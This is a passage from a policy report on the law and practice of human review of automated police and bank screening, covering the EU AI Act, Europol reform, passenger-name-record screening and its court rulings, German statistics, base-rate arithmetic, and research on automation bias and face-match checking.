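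| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop a system; two people to verify a biometric match | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority; authorisation for face searches in recordings | From 2 December 2027 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No seriously harmful decision by automation alone unless a law allows it | In national law, which was due by May 2018 |

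Older systems may have longer. The Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers and public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, as long as nobody significantly changes their design. Until the new duties apply, police who search recordings for a face have to follow data protection law and their own national rules, which vary by country.

### What "solely automated" leaves out

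The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 is the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can make exceptions by law, but must then provide safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

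Most decisions in an investigation fall outside the prohibition on solely automated decisions because a person signs them. If software proposes twenty people for surveillance and an officer approves the list, the decision is formally no longer solely automated. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen does not meet that standard, but this is difficult to prove from outside because the signature looks the same whether or not the officer thought about the list.

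The prohibition also applies only to decisions. Moving a message down a ranking, or setting the threshold for an alert, may determine the course of a case without counting as a decision about anyone. The right to human intervention is also weak in covert work, because people who do not know the police are watching them cannot ask for it.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap in a related law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores for borrowers, and banks used them to decide on loans. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The Regulation does not cover police investigations, but the wording of the two laws is similar. Under the same reasoning, a surveillance list that officers almost always accept could count as an automated decision despite the signature.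 In 2022 the Court had also required individual human review of matches in airline passenger data.

### The German ruling on police data analysis

In February 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court examined laws in the federal states of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to analyse their stored data automatically to prevent crimes. Hesse was already using hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software. Officers typed in the queries and read the results, so people were involved throughout.

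The Court nevertheless found both provisions unconstitutional. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. The police may have collected each record lawfully, but linking the records can produce new knowledge about a person. The analysis therefore interferes with that person's rights again.
2. How serious the interference is depends on the kind and quantity of data and on the methods that the law permits. Police files also contain witnesses, victims and people who merely reported something.
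3. If the law allows far-reaching analysis, the police need at least a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty.
4. The two laws allowed far-reaching analysis without requiring such a danger, and so violated the right to control one's personal data.

The Court declared Hamburg's provision void. Hesse could keep using its own provision under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, while its parliament wrote a new one. Under the judgement, a legislature can still permit automated analysis, and can set a lower threshold for it if it limits the data and methods enough to make the interference less serious.

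The judges were especially wary of self-learning systems, which may develop their own patterns so that people may be unable to trace how a system reached a result. The Court also mentioned the danger that outsiders might manipulate or gain access to software from private companies or other states.

This is the clearest legal support for the view that a later check cannot justify an unfair selection. The Court required a reason to start the analysis, and an officer could not meet that requirement by reading the results carefully. However, the ruling concerned laws for preventing crimes. Investigations of past crimes fall under other provisions, although the point that linking data is a separate interference is relevant there too.

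### The proposed reform of Europol

The EU may soon give automated analysis a larger role in cross-border cases. In June 2026 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2026) 580), which would replace the law that governs Europol. The Commission argues that criminal networks now plan across borders from the start, while each national police force sees only part of their activity. It also argues that much of the data Europol receives is unstructured, such as the contents of a seized phone.

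Under present law, Europol may, with exceptions, process personal data only about people in listed categories, such as suspects, victims and witnesses, so someone has to sort the people in the data first. The Commission calls this a serious bottleneck, because investigators often cannot tell who belongs in which category until they have analysed the data. Under the new Article 32, Europol would have to distinguish the categories only "where applicable and as far as possible". It could also process data about people outside the categories where necessary and proportionate, but it would have to inform its internal data protection officer, keep such data separate and delete it once the purpose is fulfilled.

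The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that monitors how EU bodies use personal data, supports strengthening Europol but not on these terms. According to Eunews' *Europol* (2026), the EDPS objects that Europol could process data about people with no established link to an investigation for an extended and unspecified period. The Commission's deletion rule does not fully resolve this, because if the purpose is to discover unknown links, it is hard to say when Europol has fulfilled it. The courier's sister could remain in the data for years.

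The reform would also change who decides what Europol receives. National systems would send it information automatically, and Europol would compare each upload with the data it already holds. The Commission presents the end of manual handling as a saving for national police. But it would also shift the judgement of whether a file is worth sending from the officer who sends it by hand to whoever sets the rules for the connection.

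People in national authorities would still decide whether to search a flat or arrest someone, because the proposal would give Europol no coercive powers. A member state would also decide whether to open a joint analysis case, and the authority that supplied data could restrict its use. *Upgrading Europol*, an analysis from before the proposal, reports that European police chiefs supported the same division in a statement adopted in Kraków in April 2025. The chiefs wanted Europol to expand its use of machine learning, large language models and face recognition, but insisted that investigative and coercive powers stay with the member states. National police would therefore still decide whom to arrest, but Europol's software would have more influence on whom they consider.

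Article 59 would allow Europol to develop AI applications and provide them to national police. Articles 60 and 61 cover research and the testing of AI systems in a secure environment. Article 102 would require prior authorisation, isolated processing and restricted access for research projects that use personal data, and a data protection impact assessment for some of them. These requirements would not apply when Europol develops or deploys an existing tool and the nature, scope and purpose of the processing stay the same. These safeguards are institutional oversight, meaning control by organisations rather than by the individual user. They cover how Europol builds a tool but do not specify how closely a detective should check its output.

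Article 108 has drawn particular criticism. Europol must normally consult the EDPS before it begins some kinds of sensitive processing. In urgent cases it could now begin before consulting, as long as it notified the EDPS beforehand, involved its own data protection officer and submitted the full consultation later. EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), an article by the campaign coalition Protect Not Surveil, adds that Europol could also proceed if the EDPS gave no opinion within two months. The coalition considers the internal officer too weak and dependent to replace an outside supervisor.

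The coalition's claim that Europol could process data "indiscriminately" goes further than the Commission's description, in which the tests of necessity and proportionality still apply. But the coalition is right that an exception would become normal practice, since the Commission describes a shift away from the logic of the previous rules. Its objection to Article 108 also has some merit, because an outside supervisor can still order changes later, but by then investigators may have acted on the results.

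The Commission replies that the last major reform, in 2022, already let Europol process large and complex datasets, and that its own review found no evidence of harm to fundamental rights. That finding is weak evidence, because people whose data Europol analyses will rarely find out and complain. The Commission also left technology out of its impact assessment for the new proposal, saying it already had broad support. The assessment therefore does not test the case for the AI articles.

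The Commission reports that its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments, gave a positive opinion, but the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) is headed "positive with reservations". The board reviewed a draft, which the Commission says it later revised.

### Automated decisions in the companion proposal

A second proposal, COM(2026) 314, would amend the data protection rules for EU bodies, including Europol and Eurojust. Their current rule on automated decisions closely follows Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive and prohibits such decisions unless EU law authorises them. The new wording in the European Commission's companion *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would allow a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to rest solely on automated processing only if EU law authorises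 it and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

The practical difference may be small, because both versions require a law and guarantee human intervention. The Commission describes the change as a clarification. However, courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the argument for a narrow reading is weaker when the rule begins with a permission. The new paragraph would not itself authorise any automated decision by Europol. Like the old one, it would let the affected person request human intervention but would not necessarily require a human to decide beforehand.

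The wording follows the Digital Omnibus, a wider proposal to simplify EU data law. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, commented on that proposal in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the two bodies found that the changes on automated decisions needed clarification to be meaningful and legally sound.

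Another amendment could make it harder to challenge a decision. It would let EU bodies refuse a request for access to personal data if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Europol might refuse a suspect who requests his data to prepare his defence on this ground, although it would have to prove that the request was unfounded or excessive. SCL reports that the data protection authorities warned against treating every such purpose as abuse.

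The proposal would also strengthen supervision in some respects. Nobody could alter the logs that record who used the data, and the EDPS would have the same powers over all EU bodies in this field, including the power to impose fines. The EDPS welcomed the aim of a consistent framework but thinks supervision and enforcement need further improvement, according to IDPC's *A coherent data protection framework for EU Justice and Home Affairs agencies* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

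Both proposals were at an early stage in late summer 2026. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in deciding on the Europol law. The EDPS published its opinions in August, and the Council of the European Union sent the one on the companion proposal to national delegations with a cover note dated 20 August, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council adopt the new texts, Europol's existing rules apply, including the prohibition on solely automated decisions.

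### Britain, the United States and Italy

Britain has moved further from a general ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a police decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, the police must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. They may make solely automated decisions about people without a specific law for each use, except where sensitive data such as ethnic origin or biometrics is involved. But they must inform the person, allow objections and provide human intervention on request.

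The police can postpone these safeguards if, for example, telling the person would obstruct an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This is a sensible way to handle covert work, although the review still comes after the decision.

In the United States, the main federal rules for government AI are in a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies special requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, train the operators and ensure suitable human oversight. They must also offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases.

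"A principal basis" covers more than "solely", so an agency cannot escape the requirements just by having a person sign off. But the memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, not a statute, so a later administration can replace it. It binds the FBI but not the state and local police who do most American policing.

Italian law comes closest to requiring human centrality. Article 15 of Law 132/2025 reserves to magistrates every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting judicial measures. Italian magistrates include public prosecutors as well as judges. Software may search an archive of mafia messages, but a magistrate must decide what the messages prove. The rule does not cover the police officers who prepare the file, so it protects the magistrate's decision better than the selection of the material it is based on.

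The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. It requires oversight suited to the context and the risk, and remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, but lets each state decide how to provide them. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, but the convention binds only those that ratify it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

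### What police organisations ask of themselves

Professional rules address some matters that legislation leaves open. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, adopted a covenant on AI in 2023. Its principles are that AI use should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Explainability is the hardest of these principles to meet in face matching.

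INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, published a toolkit for responsible AI in the same year. It treats human control and oversight as part of a broader principle of human autonomy. It also contains questionnaires that a police force can use to assess a system's risks and its own readiness to use it. The force answers them before buying the system, when it can still decide that it has too few trained people to check the output.

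Neither document gives a suspect a right that a court could enforce, or sets a penalty for a police force that ignores it. They can still affect practice if a force writes them into its contracts and training. For instance, a force could refuse to buy a system unless the supplier can show which facts produced an alert.

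## Can people review alerts when a system screens millions?

Even if a supplier can show which facts produced an alert, someone still has to check those facts. The invented archive of seized messages had a base rate of one in a thousand, and the police already had a reason to search it. Most air travellers and bank customers are not suspected of anything, so real targets among them are likely to be much rarer.

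### A worked example

Suppose 10 million people fly into a country and 100 of them are drug couriers. Screening software flags 90 of the couriers and only 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Reviewers therefore receive about 10,090 alerts, of which about 0.9% correctly identify a courier.

Suppose also that the reviewers are good at their job, confirming 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 couriers and about 500 innocent travellers, so about 14% of the confirmed alerts are right. The review raises precision roughly fifteenfold and spares about 9,500 innocent people further attention. But an officer at the airport who treats a confirmed alert as proof will still be wrong about six times out of seven.

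At ten minutes per alert, the review takes about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A border agency can staff that. But the reviewers spend all but about 15 of those hours on innocent people, and even at their small error rate, they make far more mistakes than there are couriers to find.

A short formula gives the number of right alerts for every wrong one after the review:

odds = (targets ÷ everyone else) × (s ÷ f) × (r ÷ e)

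As before, s is the share of targets that the software flags, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags. Reviewers confirm a share r of the true alerts and mistakenly confirm a share e of the false ones. In the example, the software multiplies the odds by 900 and the reviewers multiply them by 18, for a combined factor of 16,200, but the starting odds were only about one in 100,000.

| Change to the example | Couriers confirmed | Innocent people confirmed | Share right |
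|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| 10 couriers instead of 100 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 couriers instead of 100 | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Reviewers confirm 1% of false alerts | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewers confirm 20% of false alerts | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Reviewers confirm every true alert | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Software flags 0.01% of innocent travellers | 81 | 50 | 62% |

Recognising every courier would hardly improve the result. Rejecting false alerts reliably matters much more, and reviewers would have to confirm fewer than one in a hundred false alerts for half of the confirmed alerts to be right. The share of passengers who are couriers matters just as much. The same reviewers would do much better on a route with many couriers than on a route with few, so a police force can improve its results by screening fewer flights and choosing those where couriers are more common.

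A second reviewer who checked only the 581 confirmed alerts would need about 97 hours. If this reviewer judged independently and had the same error rates as the first, about 73 couriers and 25 innocent travellers would remain flagged, so about three quarters of the remaining alerts would be correct. This improvement would take little extra time, but the second reviewer would wrongly clear eight more couriers.

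The 5% error rate is also optimistic unless someone has measured it on flagged travellers. The software flagged these people because they resemble couriers, so they are harder to clear than passengers chosen at random. Reviewers see about 111 false alerts for each true one. They may start to reject alerts out of habit, or accept them too easily because of automation bias.

### How Europe screens air passengers

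The EU introduced screening on this scale with the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016. A passenger name record is the information an airline holds about a booking, such as the itinerary, contact details and means of payment. States may use it only against terrorism and listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, including money laundering and trafficking in people, drugs and weapons. When the European Commission proposed the law, it cited a network that used victims of human trafficking to carry drugs into Europe and bought their tickets with stolen credit cards.

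The screening has four steps:

1. Airlines send the records to a national passenger information unit before the flight arrives or departs. In Germany, the unit belongs to the Federal Criminal Police Office.
2. Software compares the records with databases and with criteria that the authorities have set in advance, which German officials call patterns.
3. If a record matches, a member of the unit reviews it individually.
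4. If the reviewer confirms the match, the unit passes it to the police, border guards or customs, who decide whether to act.

Reviewers check the two kinds of match differently. A database match suggests that the passenger is someone the police want, and the reviewer can check this by comparing dates of birth or document numbers. A pattern match might concern a traveller who paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure, on a route that couriers often use. The reviewer must then judge whether this conduct is suspicious, because there is no identity to confirm.

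### What the Court of Justice required

The human rights organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's PNR law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in case C-817/19 upheld the PNR Directive, but only on a much narrower reading than its text suggests.

According to a Commission document that the CJEU cited, individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the software had wrongly flagged at least five out of six people it identified. The Court accepted that so many false positives, along with possible missed targets, made the system less suitable for its purpose. But it did not consider the system unsuitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It added that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning"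 of the human check that follows.

On this reasoning, human review is part of what makes it lawful to screen everyone. If a state staffed its unit so thinly that reviewers only clicked through the matches, it would weaken the legal basis for the whole system as well as harming the people flagged. The Court therefore set out in some detail what the review requires:

- The unit needs enough staff and equipment, and clear, objective criteria for reviewing a match.
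- It may pass on a match only if the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion, and must hold back results that it has reason to believe are discriminatory.
- It must keep records of the processing, including the human review.
- Authorities that receive a match must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the software's result.

The Court also set conditions for the patterns. They must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. They may not rely on ethnic origin, religion or similar characteristics, even indirectly through neutral wording that puts people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. They may draw on how people prepare for and make a journey if experience links that conduct to serious crime. The unit must revise the patterns regularly and use what it has learned to reduce false positives.

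Because the Directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the judges excluded self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. Their second reason was that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, a reviewer cannot meaningfully check it and a passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

It is less clear whether a unit could use a machine-learning model that developers train once, test and then freeze. Such a model does not change its own criteria, so the first reason does not rule it out. But if no one can explain its results, the second reason applies as much as it does to a model that keeps learning.

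Passengers also need enough information to decide whether to go to court. They must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. If a case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

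### How many matches are wrong

Germany publishes more recent figures. The Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the federal government's reply to questions from the Left party in parliament, gives figures for 2025. The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives those for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
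|---|---|---|
| Passengers, with frequent flyers counted repeatedly | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases passed on | 42% | 41% |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |

In 2025 the software produced one case for roughly every 700 passengers, close to the rate in the worked example. The government says that staff review every match. The unit has 100 posts. If each post provides 1,600 working hours a year, all spent on review, staff have about 39 minutes per case. The real figure must be lower, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search its records in 2025. Even so, the workload alone does not prevent a careful check.

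The share passed on shows how often a reviewer confirmed the match, which may have no bearing on the passenger's guilt. Of the results that the unit passed on in 2025, 76,204 concerned wanted objects, a category that can include lost or stolen travel documents. The government has not evaluated what came of them. In 12,819 cases, officers met the passenger and confirmed that this was the person in the police notice. The most common result was a targeted check, in 5,408 cases. Police had asked for the whereabouts of another 2,848 people, and 2,549 were under observation or subject to covert checks.

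The difference between the older figure of one correct match in six and the German figure of two in five does not show that screening has improved. The older figure is based on people in several countries, while the German one is based on cases and includes objects. The two sets of reviewers may also have applied different standards.

The German total is almost no guide to how reviewers handle pattern matches, because 98% of the cases came from databases. The overall share would still have been about 41% if reviewers had rejected every pattern match in 2025, or if they had confirmed every one. Yet the reviewer's judgement matters most for pattern matches, because they single out people the police were not looking for. The government could clear this up by publishing how many pattern matches reviewers passed on to officers and how often officers then found evidence of a crime.

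Critics of the ruling say the judges accepted the error rate too readily. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that the Court did not say how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) goes further, arguing that a system that is wrong about five out of six people it flags is unsuitable.

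EDRi's argument depends on what happens to those five. The harm is smaller if a reviewer looks at a booking and deletes the match than if the police search the traveller, so a state might reasonably accept more errors at the first stage than at the second. A single limit for all false positives would therefore be too crude. But without any limit, a government can answer every complaint about errors by pointing to the human check. The Court could have required states to measure precision both before and after the review, and to justify the errors that remain.

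### What states have changed

The ruling obliged many states to revise their practice. They may screen all flights between the EU and other countries, but stricter conditions apply to flights within the EU. A state that faces a genuine terrorist threat may screen all flights within the EU for a limited time, and a court or independent body must be able to review that decision. Otherwise the state must select routes, travel patterns or airports for which specific indications justify screening. The Court also ruled out keeping every passenger's data for the five years that the Directive had allowed.

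De Capitani (2023), in *Passenger name record (PNR) data*, complained that states should have reviewed their laws after the ruling but had not. According to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*, however, Commission official Rob Rozenburg told members of the European Parliament that states were making significant progress, although at different speeds. He also said that Belgium could not, in principle, keep its existing law. Forget, in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, found that the Belgian draft that followed interpreted the Court's conditions very flexibly.

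In March 2025, nearly three years after the judgement, the European Data Protection Board adopted further guidance for passenger information units. According to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), the Board still saw an urgent need to amend national laws.

Germany has changed how long it keeps the data. In 2025 it automatically deleted about 586 million records after six months and kept about 399,000 with identifying details masked. Judges approved searches of the masked records in 330 cases. Germany's selection of flights is harder to reconcile with the ruling. The German government says it chooses flights within the EU according to a risk assessment, but by the end of 2025 it was processing data from every such route into Germany and from 235 routes out of it. Because this leaves little selection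 of incoming routes, the government would need to show a terrorist threat that justifies covering them all.

With better data, fewer people may come under suspicion because of a misspelt name. Two EU regulations adopted in December 2024 will require airlines to send check-in information through a central EU router, which was still under construction in June 2026. The authorities could use this information to verify the details in a booking. It will not help much with alerts based on travel patterns, because accurate booking details do not show why someone bought a one-way ticket.

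### Money-laundering alerts in banks

Banks also screen large numbers of mostly innocent people, but their own employees carry out the first checks. Some alerts come from fixed rules, which might flag a customer who makes several cash deposits just below a reporting threshold, or an account where money arrives and leaves within hours. Others come from statistical models that compare a customer's payments with their past payments or with similar accounts. Banks may also train a model on accounts they reported earlier, in which case it learns to flag what analysts found suspicious, which was not necessarily criminal.

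An analyst typically looks at the alert first and either closes it or passes it to an investigator. The investigator may ask the customer where the money came from. A compliance officer then decides whether to report the suspicion to the state's financial intelligence unit, which analyses such reports and forwards some of them to the police. Few of these people ever learn whether a particular customer was laundering money.

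This makes false-alert rates in banking hard to interpret. Suppose software raises 1,000 alerts. Analysts close 900, the bank reports 40 of the remaining 100, the police investigate four, and one case ends in a conviction. The false-alert rate is 90% if every alert the analysts leave open counts as correct, 96% if only reported alerts count, 99.6% if only investigated alerts count, and 99.9% if only alerts that lead to a conviction count. The 99.9% figure probably overstates the error, because the police may lack the time to follow up a correct report. The 90% figure may understate it, because cautious analysts leave doubtful cases open.

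A supplier who advertises that new software halves false alerts should state how it defines a false alert and how many true alerts the software lost, because software can halve false alerts simply by raising the alert threshold. An independent test would need to mix alerts from the old and new systems and have investigators judge them without knowing which system produced each one.

Employees also have reasons to err on the side of suspicion. A bank that misses a laundering operation may face a large fine, but a customer it wrongly reports usually does not find out. If an analyst also has a daily quota of alerts, the safest way to save time may be to escalate any case that is hard to explain.

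The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which will apply to banks from July 2027, allows automated decisions in this field under certain conditions. In Article 76, the European Union requires "meaningful human intervention" when a bank decides any of the following:

- whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer;
- whether to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a lasting customer relationship;
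- whether to check a customer more or less thoroughly.

The person's task is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The customer may also ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

The list leaves out some important decisions, such as the choice of threshold and the order in which analysts see alerts. It also omits closing an alert, so a bank could argue that software may close low-scoring alerts without anyone reading them. Holding a regular customer's payment falls outside the wording too, unless the bank is in effect deciding whether to keep the customer. The rule is narrower than the Court's requirement for passenger data, under which a person must review every match before the unit passes it on.

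### What review costs people whom the system wrongly flags

Most travellers whom software wrongly flags never notice, because a reviewer reads their booking and dismisses the match. The review is still an intrusion, since the records can reveal who they travel with, what they can afford, and sometimes a diet or an illness. The CJEU counted this closer analysis of innocent people's data as part of the interference with their rights.

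Reviewers who look at more information about each passenger will probably clear more innocent people, but they have to read more about all 10,000 passengers. A reviewer can limit the extra reading by starting with the detail most likely to settle the case, such as a date of birth, and stopping if it rules the passenger out.

The 500 travellers whom reviewers wrongly confirm face worse consequences. Officers may question them, search their luggage and make them miss a connection. They may never learn why officers picked them. According to Verfassungsblog, the ruling implies that authorities must notify people after a verified match. In 2023, neither the Directive nor most national laws expressly required this. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that some of the limits the Court introduced have no basis in the Directive's text, which may make it easier for states to overlook them.

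A mistake can affect a bank's customers for longer. A shop owner whose account is frozen cannot pay staff or suppliers, and other banks may be reluctant to take on someone whose account was closed. Repeated screening increases the number of people affected. If a bank wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent customers each month and the errors fall at random, it flags about 6% of them within a year. In practice, the errors are likely to affect some people repeatedly. A restaurant owner who deposits cash every week may keep setting off the same rule, just as a traveller who shares a name with a wanted man may face questions on every trip.

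Reviewers could prevent some of this by recording why they dismissed an alert and setting the software not to raise alerts with the same explanation again. But such an exemption needs an expiry date, since criminals could also use the restaurant once the bank has stopped looking at it.

### Who checks the cases that the system never flagged?

In the worked example, the software misses ten couriers and the reviewers wrongly clear another nine. A supervisor can find some of the nine by having a colleague review a sample of dismissed alerts. The ten that the software missed are among almost 10 million travellers it did not flag. Officers who searched these travellers at random would need about a million searches to find each courier, so random checks cannot realistically measure how many the software misses.

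A passenger information unit has better ways to look for missed targets:

- When police catch a courier through a tip-off or a customs search, the unit can check whether the software had flagged the journey.
- It can add invented bookings that imitate known smuggling methods and count how many the software flags.
- It can have staff review some cases just below the threshold, where missed targets are likely to be more common than among all travellers.

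Banks can use the same methods with accounts that turn up in later police investigations. None of these methods gives a complete answer. Couriers whom the police catch through informants may differ from those who escape, and invented bookings test only smuggling methods that somebody has already thought of. Still, a unit that used all three would know much more about what it misses than one that only counted confirmed matches.

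The law addresses this problem less thoroughly than false positives. The CJEU acknowledged that the system could miss people, but its detailed requirements for human review apply only after the software produces a match. The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority monitor whether the processing is lawful and non-discriminatory. That could lead them to examine the patterns, but it does not require them to find out how many traffickers the system missed.

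Privacy rules also limit how far back anyone can look. Police may ask for a search of older passenger records if new circumstances give them grounds for suspicion, but a court or independent authority must normally approve it. In Germany, the unit deletes almost all records older than six months. This protects millions of innocent travellers, but if police arrest a courier a year after a flight, the unit can no longer find out that it overlooked that person. It could keep anonymous test results without keeping everyone's bookings.

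The German system does not screen every air traveller. The airlines connected to it carry about 91% of passengers. The country's passenger-data law does not cover private flights, so neither the software nor the reviewers check people who travel on them. The German government says it has no information on whether criminals use private flights for money laundering or for smuggling people, drugs or weapons.

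## How well do people catch a system's mistakes, and what helps?

The worked example of the air passengers assumed that reviewers wrongly confirm one false alert in twenty. Most measurements of real people show higher error rates, and the rates vary too much for any police force to plan with a single figure. Hardly any of the measurements concern organised crime. They come from street policing, face matching, a military academy and a child-protection hotline, where people use similar tools on different cases.

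### Deferring, overlooking and choosing

Researchers call the two forms of automation bias errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting "cocaine" as the translation of a word even though the same chat contains photographs of a sofa, and an error of omission by missing a courier's message to his sister because the system did not flag it. Pilots are the usual example of omission. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to rely on the system's signals and stop looking for trouble themselves.

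Selective adherence means following a system's advice only when it confirms what one already believes. It can look like independent judgement. A detective who rejects half of a system's suggestions seems vigilant, but if he rejects only those that point away from the person he already suspects, he will accept every error that supports his suspicion.

People can also reject a system's output when it is more reliable than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes. In 1988, the ship's combat system correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

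A remedy for one of these tendencies can make another worse. If a supervisor warns an analyst that the software often gets slang wrong, the analyst may start rejecting good translations along with bad ones. The warning also doesn't help her find messages that the software never showed her.

### Dutch police and predicted escape routes

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) in which they had to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes, showed two places where the officer could wait and recommended one. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would normally favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders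 to escape by motorway in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the place officers would favour and whether it gave a short reason. The officers completed 294 scenarios in all.

The officers rated their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice fitted their professional judgement. When it did not, trust averaged 4.7 if the advice came without a reason and 5.0 if it came with one. The difference between advice that fitted and advice that did not was statistically significant, but the difference made by giving a reason was small enough to be due to chance. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Each additional point of trust raised the odds of following it by roughly a quarter, although that estimate is very uncertain.

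Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI advice that confirms what they already thought. Their experiment supports this indirectly, because officers trusted advice more when it matched their own view, and higher trust was associated with following the advice. The hypotheses did not include a direct test of whether officers followed matching advice more often. Even when the advice did not match, trust was still above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers did not define either place as the correct one, so the experiment did not measure how many errors officers would catch.

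If people in organised crime work also tend to trust software that agrees with them, an experienced detective may well reject an absurd ranking. But a detective who wrongly believes that the courier's cousin runs the network will be inclined to trust software that confirms his belief, and to trust it less if it correctly contradicts him. Selten and colleagues therefore argue that organisations cannot rely on individual officers alone to judge the quality of a system.

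### False face matches

Researchers have tested face checking for longer than most other kinds of review, and the early results were poor. David White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave Australian passport officers lists of possible matches like those that face recognition software produces. The officers made errors in more than half of the searches for adults and did no better than untrained students. Specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Examiners learn to compare features one at a time instead of trusting their overall impression of a face.

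The software has since become much more accurate, so the false matches that remain are between people who look very alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied how this affects the human check. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,100 people and picked out pairs that an algorithm would wrongly match. Then 801 volunteers without training in face comparison each judged twelve pairs, nine of them false matches and three true.

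The false matches came from three ranges of security settings. In the lower range, the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and in the higher range, between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lower range and 21% from the higher range, counting "I am not sure" as a rejection.

| Algorithm | Lower setting | Medium setting | Higher setting |
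|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

These percentages of false matches accepted follow from two measures that Edakoth and colleagues report for each algorithm. Sensitivity, written d′, expresses how well reviewers tell true matches from false ones. The criterion, c, expresses how strongly they lean towards answering "different people". The conversion is:

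share of false matches accepted = Φ(−c − d′/2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For algorithm C at the higher setting, d′ was 1.06 and c was 0.02, so x is −0.55 and the share is 29%.

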